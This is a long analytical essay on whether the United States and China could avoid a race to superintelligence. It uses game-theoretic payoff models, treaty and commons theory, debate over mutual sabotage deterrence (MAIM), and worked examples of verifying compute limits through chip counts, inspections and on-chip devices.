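Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing would still be dangerous even if technical research made superintelligence safe in time, as supporters of racing often hope. The risks of a seizure of power and a preventive war would remain. Rapid change could also disrupt society repeatedly until it could no longer recover, or people might gradually lose control by handing over too many decisions to AI, even if every system obeyed them.

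Several modest risks can add up to a large one. If five independent dangers each had a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 14 per cent, above the 10 per cent threshold in the essay's example. A government could therefore think each danger unlikely and still have reason to hold back, though these numbers are only illustrative.

Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that shows a system is dangerous has little value if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

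Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their case as a series of changes to a game. They stress that the ranking of the payoffs matters more than the exact numbers.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The view of those who favour racing** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **A race is more dangerous than they think** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **A decisive advantage is less likely** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
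| **Cooperation brings further benefits** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change makes a race worse but leaves the Prisoner's Dilemma intact, because the payoff for racing alone is still 4. This seems to understate their own argument. A lone racer would face many of the same dangers, so its payoff should fall too, and in the essay's model that fall turns the game into a Stag Hunt.

The next change reflects doubt that a small lead would be decisive. A state might need to be many generations ahead to dominate its rival, and the rival could steal its model or sabotage its data centres before then. With this change, a state gains no more by racing alone than by joint restraint. The final change produces a proper Stag Hunt, in which restraint is worthwhile if the rival is at least one-third likely to restrain itself. But this change depends on cooperation working well once the parties try it, which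 a sceptic would not accept.

They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to, and that a state's own behaviour affects the odds. In 2025, they thought no real race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing fairly little and anyone could download many of the leading models. An American decision to race could persuade China to race too. This is a useful addition to the models above, in which trust is fixed, but it also means that one side's mistaken fear can start the race.

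### What leaders believe

A catastrophe can deter a government only if its leaders think it might happen. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They also report that Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe.

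Disagreement about the risk can be as damaging as indifference to it. Suppose the real risk is 20 per cent and Beijing knows it, but Washington thinks it is 5 per cent. Washington then believes it faces the payoffs in the first column of the essay's model, so it builds regardless of what Beijing does. Beijing expects this and builds too, since −18 is better than −26. Each ends up with −18 when both could have had 0. More trust would not have helped, but better evidence might have, if Washington believed it.

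The problem grows with the number of developers. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect that adding states to their model would leave less room for a moratorium.

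Some leaders may also understand the danger and still want to take the gamble. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive will die without large advances in medicine. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we count only the interests of people who already exist. He says in the online version that a full judgement would have to include other important factors.

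The case for restraint is much weaker if "self-interest" means the interest of the person running a country rather than that of the country itself. Suppose a ruler has 15 years left to live, cares only about his own lifespan, and thinks superintelligence would give him 1,000 years instead. He would gain 985 years by winning and lose 15 in a catastrophe, so he would build alone at any risk of catastrophe below 98.5 per cent. Few leaders are likely to be that selfish, and one who expected to get the same life-extending medicine from a foreign laboratory would have less reason to build first.

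### When the danger falls

Even without a treaty, no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues therefore think governments have good reason to share safety research, much as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

In the essay's model, sharing safety techniques can turn the Stag Hunt back into a Prisoner's Dilemma, as happens if it cuts the risk from 12 to 8 per cent. States that would have raced anyway are better off, because each one's expected loss from a race falls from 10.8 to 7.2. But states that trusted each other enough to hold back at 12 per cent may now start racing. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because selfish actors will take larger gambles than would be good for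 humanity.

A pause could fail for the same reason if it succeeded in making the technology safer. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the first government to decide that the risk had fallen to 9 per cent would have a reason to restart, even if its rival still put the risk at 15. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect that, if states could reconsider their choice over time, each would pause only until further safety was worth less to it than being first. Any agreement would therefore need a joint test of when development was safe enough to resume, because a government deciding alone would be tempted to resume early.

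## The reply that reciprocity and threats can replace trust

Once the danger of losing control seems small compared with what they could gain, both states again face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Another reply to the sceptics is that, even then, selfish rivals can cooperate for a long time if each can punish the other for a breach.

Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, popularised the argument in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He asked game theorists for computer programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other 200 times, with the same payoffs as the example near the start (5, 3, 1 and 0). Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, was the simplest, and it won. It cooperates in the opening round and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 62 entries, which tit for tat also won.

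Axelrod also used Tony Ashworth's research on the trenches of the First World War. In quiet sectors, units that faced each other for weeks often fired at predictable times and places, so that nobody needed to get hurt. Each side knew that a serious attack would bring retaliation. The soldiers were enemies and their generals opposed the arrangement, but it broke down only when headquarters ordered raids, which the men could not easily fake.

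### How much the future has to matter

Whether a threat of retaliation works depends on how much each side cares about later rounds. Let *w* be the value of a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. *T*, *R* and *P* are the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs. If any breach makes both sides defect for good, a state facing a partner who restrains itself can expect:

- from keeping the agreement: *R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *w*)
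- from breaking it: *T* + *wP* + *w*²*P* + … = *T* + *wP* / (1 − *w*)

Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) and rearranging shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good when

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2 divided by 4, or 0.5. At a weight of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14. Tit for tat is more forgiving, so it needs a higher weight, about 0.67. Below that weight, a player can profit by alternating between defection and restraint.

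The formula assumes that the victim responds in the next round. A cheat who goes unnoticed for longer collects 5 in every round until the victim retaliates. With a weight of 0.9, permanent retaliation still deters cheating if it begins within six rounds, but not if it takes seven.

Tit-for-tat also handles false alarms badly. If one player mistakes restraint for a breach, it retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. In 1995, Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod found that tit-for-tat players do better if they forgive some apparent breaches. Forgiveness is sensible when each breach does limited damage, but a government would be reluctant to overlook what might be a secret superintelligence project.

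Axelrod and Robert Keohane applied the theory to governments in a 1985 article, *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*. They argued that the future influences present choices more when governments plan far ahead, face similar stakes from round to round, and get prompt, reliable information about each other's conduct. Retaliation is harder with many players, because the victims must identify the cheater, direct the penalty at it, and find someone willing to bear the burden of punishing it. AI has two leading states, which makes retaliation easier, but its stakes are unsteady because one breakthrough could matter more than ten years of ordinary progress.

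Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explains why governments might build institutions for this purpose. He argued that international institutions can outlast the dominance of the state that founded them because members find them useful. Such institutions provide information, set standards for judging conduct and make later deals easier to negotiate. They can also link one issue to another, so that a government caught cheating on AI might lose a trade deal it wanted. But a quarrel over tariffs could then wreck the AI agreement.

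### When there may be no next round

Sceptics have a powerful objection that if one side gains a decisive lead in AI, the repeated game ends and nobody can punish that side for breaking the agreement. A simple way to model this is to multiply the weight on the next round by the chance that the round takes place. The table starts from a weight of 0.9 and assumes that neither side gets anything after the game ends.

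| Chance per round that the game ends | Effective weight | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0.90 | 30 | 14 |
| **20%** | 0.72 | 10.7 | 7.6 |
| **50%** | 0.45 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Cooperation holds at 20 per cent and fails at 50 per cent, and the turning point is about 44 per cent. Even at 20 per cent, retaliation must now begin within two rounds instead of six.

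This calculation overstates the case for cooperation because it assumes that the game ends by chance and that the ending affects both sides equally. A breach could itself produce the decisive lead. If the side that cheats in the top row also has some chance of winning a lead worth 100, breaking the agreement becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds about 19 per cent.

Abraham and colleagues hold the chance of AGI constant in their RAND model, but they acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If both governments came to expect a race in a particular year, that year would act as the known last round of a repeated game, and the agreement might unravel well before then.

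*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. Leaving aside the fixed cost of attacking, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds *D*(1 − *π*)/*π*, where *D* is the damage from retaliation and *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy. If *D* is 100, the prize must exceed 900 when *π* is 10 per cent, but only about 11 when it is 90 per cent. Submarines and hidden missiles keep *π* low, so each side can wait. The paper assumes that the first state to control AGI would dominate its rival completely, so the rival could not retaliate. If the first state lost control of its AGI, both states would be ruined.

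James Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, which bears directly on that assumption. If he is right, a beaten rival that still had its nuclear submarines could make further demands, so the game would continue, though on worse terms. The last-round objection is therefore strongest against someone who expects superintelligence to disarm a nuclear power, and much weaker against someone who expects it mainly to make its owner rich.

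### Treaties that enforce themselves

Axelrod's players meet in pairs, but a treaty may need many members. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He calls an agreement self-enforcing if keeping it is in each party's own interest, even without a higher authority to enforce it.

Suppose each of ten states can restrain its AI development at a loss of 5 to itself, and each state's restraint is worth 2 to every state, including itself. No state restrains alone, because it would lose 5 to gain 2. A treaty among three states can work, since each loses 5 but gains 6. If one left, the other two would gain only 4 each and would give up, so all three stay. A treaty among four would not hold. Each member would net 3 by staying but 6 by leaving, because the other three would carry on without it.

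| Value to each state of one state's restraint | Members the treaty can hold | Net gain per state if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | 9 | 1 |
| **2** | 3 | 15 |
| **4** | 2 | 35 |

The treaty can keep nearly everyone as a member only when there is little to gain from it. When restraint is very valuable, a small group will continue to restrain itself whatever the others do, so the others can safely rely on that group and stop restraining themselves. Governments can attract more members by asking less of each, which is why treaties tend to have fewer members the more they require.

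This is less discouraging for AI than for the climate, because restraint by the United States and China would cover most frontier development. Two members can hold each other to a treaty fairly easily if each knows that leaving would end the treaty. But their restraint would also give everyone else time to catch up, so a treaty between the two might not be enough for long.

Barrett's best-known remedies come from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade in those chemicals with states that stayed out. It took effect only after at least 11 states had joined, representing two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, so the first states to sign did not have to act alone.

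Both devices help in the example with a value of 2. If the treaty requires all ten states before it starts, a state that refuses gets 0 instead of 15, so it joins. Once the treaty is running, a state that leaves gets 18 instead of 15, because the other nine carry on. A trade penalty of more than 3 makes leaving worse than staying, provided the other states are willing to impose it.

For AI, the obvious penalty is to cut non-members off from advanced chips. Only a few companies make these chips and the machines that produce them, so a small group of governments could enforce the ban. But the United States already withholds its best chips from China, so the threat would put less pressure on China to join. The United States could instead offer those chips as a reward for joining, but they would strengthen China in any later dispute, which brings back the commitment problem.

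### Shared pastures and shared risks

Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had looked after common resources for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each family send only as many cows to the high pasture as it could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half the money, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements like this one tended to share.

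| Ostrom's condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| **Clear limits on who may use the resource** | Partly: few can build frontier models today, but techniques spread |
| **Rules that suit local conditions** | Partly: the technology changes faster than the rules |
| **Users help to change the rules** | Yes for states and large companies, much less for the public |
| **Monitors who are users or answer to them** | Mostly no |
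| **Penalties that start small and rise** | Possible for companies, hard between states |
| **Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes** | The US–Chinese incident channel is a beginning |
| **Outside authorities let users organise** | Yes for states, but competition law may hinder companies |
| **Smaller bodies nested within larger ones** | Partly: companies, states and the United Nations all have rules |

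Monitoring is the most serious gap. Farmers sharing an irrigation canal can watch their neighbours with little effort while waiting for their own turn, but an American laboratory cannot easily see what a Chinese one is training.

Small penalties are also poorly suited to AI. A family that grazes one cow too many does limited damage, so its neighbours can warn it first and fine it later. The communities Ostrom studied could learn from mistakes, and their members expected their children to live under the same rules. In 1999 she and her colleagues warned that global resources are harder to manage because there are more people to organise, change is faster and "we have only one globe with which to experiment".

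In a 1992 laboratory study by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, students shared a resource that they could easily overuse. Groups that could fine each other but not talk lost much of the benefit to the fines. Groups that could talk and chose their own system of fines kept about 90 per cent of the possible gains. This suggests that Washington and Beijing would do better to negotiate penalties than to improvise them, although students playing for small sums had much less to fear from each other than the two governments do.

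### Sabotage before the last round

Retaliation comes too late if the breach ends the game, but a state could attack its rival's AI project before it is finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy based on this idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself.

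Under MAIM, a state that tries to get superintelligence for itself can expect its rivals to disable the project. They might start by secretly sabotaging its training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats to assets unrelated to AI. The target has a chance to stop after each step.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect this standoff to be stable because no great power could trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence, so each has a strong motive to intervene. Each also has the means, because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, many laboratories have weak security, and the supply chain for advanced chips has a few fragile links. Protecting a project against intervention would cost money and slow it down. They want states to discuss limits, accept inspections and avoid heavy fortification,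 so that each project stays visible and vulnerable. The standoff is supposed to last some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

Critics often complain that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, lists unclear red lines, poor visibility, and doubt about who carried out an attack and about the ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM prevents a project from succeeding, so it needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker. This is a good answer on the last two points, but it makes red lines and visibility more important, since a state has to know when to act.

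Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development carried out entirely by AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting advanced AI development altogether, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about as late as anyone could respond. A laboratory could also approach the line gradually, handing a little more research to its systems each month, without giving rivals an obvious reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even when they are vague, and that nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on America's power grid would have to be before Washington retaliated. But unlike an attack on a power grid, a gradual change inside a laboratory is not a visible event.

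They also disagree about how much time there would be. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. Either way, someone has to notice that it has begun. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, and needs a convincing threat to obtain the inspections.

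Even a well-timed attack might only delay the project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11 per cent of those it could have hit, according to MIRI. Developers can also restart a spoiled training run from an earlier copy. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM's basic threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

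Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses its project whether it obeys the threat or defies it and is sabotaged, so it may as well try. A project that costs 10 and would win a prize of 100 is worth starting if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of surviving. To deter such a project, sabotage would therefore have to stop at least nine attempts in ten, unless the threat also included further punishment or the government feared losing control. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger measures. They are probably right, but those stronger measures are the most dangerous part of the plan.

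Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in deterrence because it slows both sides, whereas racing speeds them up. But they warn that better surveillance may make covert sabotage impossible, so that a state could uphold its threat only by firing missiles at a data centre and risking nuclear war. Covert attacks are also dangerous because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, a state may enter a crisis without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems, and both sides may then expect to win.

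Hendrycks and Khoja say that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps would at least make them more predictable. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports their claim that states will use force to keep a rival from getting a decisive weapon. It is much less reassuring about escalation, because China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

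MIRI would draw the red lines earlier, around chip factories or the large concentrations of computing power that frontier training requires. Outsiders could see such sites more easily and would have more time to react, but the limits would delay some of AI's benefits. Other analysts would rely less on sabotage. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the race. This resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which works only if each side's projects remain easy to damage.

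### When sabotage becomes routine

Root modelled the American–Chinese AI race for RAND in June 2026 and reached a more pessimistic result. In his basic game, which the two states play once, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, which leaves both states poorer than they could have been. Both carry out the sabotage, whereas MAIM's supporters hope the threat of it will keep the peace.

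The war games MIRI describes also show that sabotage can become a habit without working as a deterrent. Teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept developing AI, only more slowly. There were only a handful of games, so they are weak evidence about real governments.

Root found that repetition made competition worse, as did powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike. This does not refute Axelrod, whose work might lead one to expect repetition to help. In his tournaments, every round began with the same payoffs, and no player could use the winnings from one round to cripple its opponent in the next. Where an early lead carries over, waiting to retaliate puts a side at a disadvantage, and a long future gives each side more to gain by getting ahead now. Threats alone did not produce restraint in Root's models, and the prospects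 for restraint improved only when he added the existential and systemic risks mentioned earlier.

### Threats and rules

A balance of threats is not cooperative governance if each state decides alone what it will tolerate and prepares to attack anything beyond that. The states restrain each other, but neither has helped to write a rule or agreed to keep one. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the simplest forms of MAIM need no treaty, but they describe deterrence as "an organic pathway toward cooperation", since rivals who can damage each other's projects have reason to discuss when they would do so.

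The more stable version of MAIM would be cooperative governance, because Washington and Beijing would negotiate the red lines, admit inspectors and keep an agreement not to fortify their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences and so remain vulnerable to each other. Such a deal would need less trust than an ordinary promise, because each side would keep the means to respond. But each would have to leave its most valuable AI projects exposed to a rival, and a government that suspected the other of planning to strike first would probably start fortifying.

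## Whether a secret breach can be detected in time to answer it

Whether states rely on treaties, penalties or sabotage, they first have to notice that a rival has broken its word. Sceptics expect them to notice too late, because a state that had agreed to hold back could train a dangerous model in secret, and its rivals might learn of it only once the model was in use. Defenders of verification answer that states don't need to trust each other if inspections are good, since even a dishonest government has little reason to cheat if it expects to be caught. Whether detection comes soon enough depends largely on the response window, the time a state has to act on a rival's secret advance before it becomes decisive.

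### How good detection has to be

The general rule behind the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example is that a state loses by cheating if the chance of a timely response, multiplied by the loss the response would cause, is greater than the gain from cheating. Suppose a state would gain 20 from an unanswered breach and lose 50 from a timely response. If the chance of a timely response is 60 per cent, the expected loss of 30 exceeds the gain, so the state does better to comply. The break-even point is 40 per cent, so inspectors could miss more than half of all breaches and still deter cheating.

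A state also has to act on what it finds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If the victim in the example acted on only half of its discoveries, the chance of a timely response would fall to 30 per cent and cheating would be worthwhile again.

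The risk of a false alarm is one reason a government might hesitate to respond. A reader commenting on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a proposal for monitoring data centres, objected that the deterrence argument works only if an alarm really means cheating. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is cheating this year. Its monitors would raise an alarm 80 per cent of the time if the rival were cheating and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. After an alarm, the chance of a real breach is still only about 30 per cent. A sensible government would investigate before restarting its own programme, which would use up part of the response window.

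### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for detecting a breach start with computing power. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisory board, calls it one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because frontier AI requires it. Chips are also physical objects made in a few factories, so inspectors can count them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sorts possible checks by how soon they could work. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in. Some tracking already happens without consent. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up in China* (2025) reports that American authorities hid trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips to build cases against smugglers.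 Tracking selected shipments helps with that, but it cannot show how many chips China has.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, shows how strict chip counting might have to be. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) together outside monitored sites. At half their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach the upper limit, but a hundred such groups training one model together would take about two weeks if they lost no efficiency.

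Real groups would lose some efficiency because training requires chips to exchange a lot of data. Better methods for distributed training are reducing that loss, which is why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If the amount needed halved every year, a hidden project could use an eighth as many chips after three years. The draft agreement therefore restricts some research as well, but inspectors would find a new algorithm much harder to detect than a new data centre.

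Electricity use can help reveal a large site. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them at full load need at least 70 megawatts, while 16 need about as much power as a home car charger. Power use is a much less reliable guide to what the chips are doing, especially if the operator is trying to disguise it.

A data centre could keep records of every job to show that too little chip time was left over for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the recorded work and compare the results. Neither side would want the other to see its code, so they would need a data centre that both trusted, which would be difficult to set up. Training is also harder to check this way than answering users' questions, because each step depends on the ones before it and repeating a run does not automatically give identical results.

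Devices on the chips themselves might do more. A chip could show roughly where it is by how quickly it answers signals from servers in known places, provided nobody has stolen the secret key it uses to identify itself. A more ambitious design adds a separate processor, in a tamper-resistant case, to record what the chip does or block forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version within two years and fit it to existing chips. But *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cautions that nobody has yet established how well some hardware methods work in the real world.

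Inspectors would also have to check the devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a cheat slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. It would almost always miss a single compromised device, and one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

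Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can reveal things that instruments cannot measure, but a government can threaten the people who know about a breach.

| Check | Can it start now? | Smaller, scattered training runs | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip counts** | Yes, with access | More small stocks to find | Fewer missing chips matter |
| **Data-centre inspection** | Yes, with access | Many more sites to visit | A small part of a site may be enough |
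| **Power use** | Yes, for finding large sites | Small sites are hard to notice | Hidden projects use less power |
| **Training records** | Needs shared, trusted facilities | Inspectors must combine many records | Less unexplained chip time matters |
| **On-chip devices** | Needs development | Still useful if every important chip has one | Older chips without devices matter more |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Yes | Staff at many sites may know | A smaller team can keep the secret |

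Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Three independent checks that each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a breach would together catch it about 66 per cent of the time. But in practice the checks might not be independent. A secret site full of smuggled chips could escape the chip count, the inspections and the training records all at once, leaving only intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find it.

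### What the inspected side gives away

Even reliable inspections may be unacceptable to the state being inspected. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms races are so common, because a state can prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access. Their explanation is that inspectors also learn other things, which may include how to attack the base they are searching for banned weapons.

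In one model, one state might arm in secret and the other might respond with an attack or an arms build-up. Inspectors have to see enough to make cheating unprofitable, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. The first requirement (transparency) sets a minimum level of access, and the second (security) sets a maximum. No agreement is possible if the minimum is higher than the maximum.

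Suppose inspections must catch 40 per cent of breaches to deter cheating, and the inspecting state would turn on its partner once it had gained a military advantage of more than 15 units. If every ten percentage points of detection give it an advantage of 3 units, inspections can safely catch up to 50 per cent of breaches, and an agreement is possible. If every ten points give it 5 units, the limit is 30 per cent, which is too low to deter cheating. A promise not to misuse the information would not help, because the inspected state could not rely on it.

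In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, an agreement would always be possible without perfect monitoring, however tempting the breach and however slow the response. They therefore see the need to protect military secrets as a bigger obstacle than the temptation to cheat or the speed of the weapon.

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases support this fairly well. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to keep Germany militarily weaker, but Britain resisted because inspectors might find weaknesses in its own forces. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which spies could count from outside. Iraq obstructed inspectors even after suspending its banned weapons programmes, because it feared that Washington would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent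 of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

An AI data centre may hold military work, trade secrets and the private data of millions of customers. Inspectors might also learn where its cooling or power supply is easiest to sabotage. Scher and colleagues concede that verifying compliance with their draft agreement could leak sensitive information.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies to see which kinds states had managed to limit. They asked how easily outsiders could tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy used it.

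| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: restricted inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections that states accepted | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

They put AI in the last group, the "dead zone" described earlier, and predict that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Their prediction is more convincing for rules about military AI than for a cap on the size of training runs. Such a cap applies to civilian and military projects alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart, but they would still be working in places full of secrets.

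Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. A ban on certain cyberattacks, for example, needs no inspection of anyone's software. But the other side can respond only after the damage is done, so a ban of this kind would be a poor safeguard against a system that nobody could control.

### Checks that reveal compliance and little else

Defenders of verification try to escape this trade-off by designing checks that answer one question and reveal almost nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes tapping every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The taps would record only a hash of the data, a short code that anyone holding the data can recalculate but that does not reveal the contents. An auditor could later pick a hash and ask the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which would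 check that the data matched the hash and complied with the rules, without showing it to the auditor.

An operator that trained a forbidden model would then struggle to get the results out without leaving a trace. But the taps cannot detect a disk being carried out of the building, and they don't cover data centres that inspectors don't know exist.

A simpler check limits the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast internal links and only a slow link to the outside. It could answer users' questions efficiently but could not contribute much to a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the code.

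The two sides might also build the equipment without trusting each other. Aarne and Petrie describe a chip guarded by two processors, one from each rival bloc. The chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. In their example, overhead rises from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Both sides would still need to trust the chip's tamper-proof case, which could be one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues for doing without jointly trusted chips. A state that secretly breaks an agreement wants above all to stay hidden, so an imperfect check can deter it if the risk of exposure is high enough.

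If these designs work, they weaken Coe and Vaynman's objection for declared data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) considers several approaches workable and argues that early research could make inspections cheaper and less of a security risk. Harack is less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where the political obstacles are severe.

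Hidden sites remain the hardest problem. Looking for them may mean searching military bases at short notice, and no technical device can keep inspectors from seeing what else is there. A government that refuses such searches now may accept them later if its politics change. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can sometimes make arms control possible.

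### Why the response window shrinks

Checks that work at the start of a pause may become too slow later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two countries could sustain a voluntary pause when one is ahead of the other. In the main example, the follower is six months behind, and at first 81 per cent of its progress comes from the leader's earlier discoveries. These discoveries help less as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops.

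A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose the follower's own research closes a fixed distance *a* every month, and learning from the leader closes a share *δ* of whatever gap remains. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months

If learning from the leader is at first 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, this comes to twice the original lag.

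During the pause neither country improves its models, but Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. Because returns diminish, research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that starts cheating later begins from the same position with more chips, so the time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.74 by month 24. The leader then has less than half as long to react, even though its visible advantage hasn't changed.

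Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if they race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if nobody responds in time and 1.0 if its rival restarts. Cheating therefore gains a country at most 0.7 over pausing, and a timely response reduces the cheater's payoff by 2.2, so a 32 per cent chance of such a response is enough to deter cheating.

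Monitoring produces an average of *m* findings a month against a country that is cheating, so the chance of at least one finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With a 12-month window, *m* has to be 0.032 for that chance to reach the 32 per cent needed to deter cheating, which means an average wait of 31 months for a finding. Halving the window doubles the *m* required. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither country will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause. They will therefore accept monitoring that produces at most 0.056 findings a month, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

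| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Payoff from the pause after monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 to the countries, and after month 18.9 the pause is worth less than that. Better monitoring is still technically possible, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which a pause can hold |
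|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Restarting takes two months** | 10.9 |
| **Computing power doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **Both countries do the same safety research** | 25.5 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | It cannot start |
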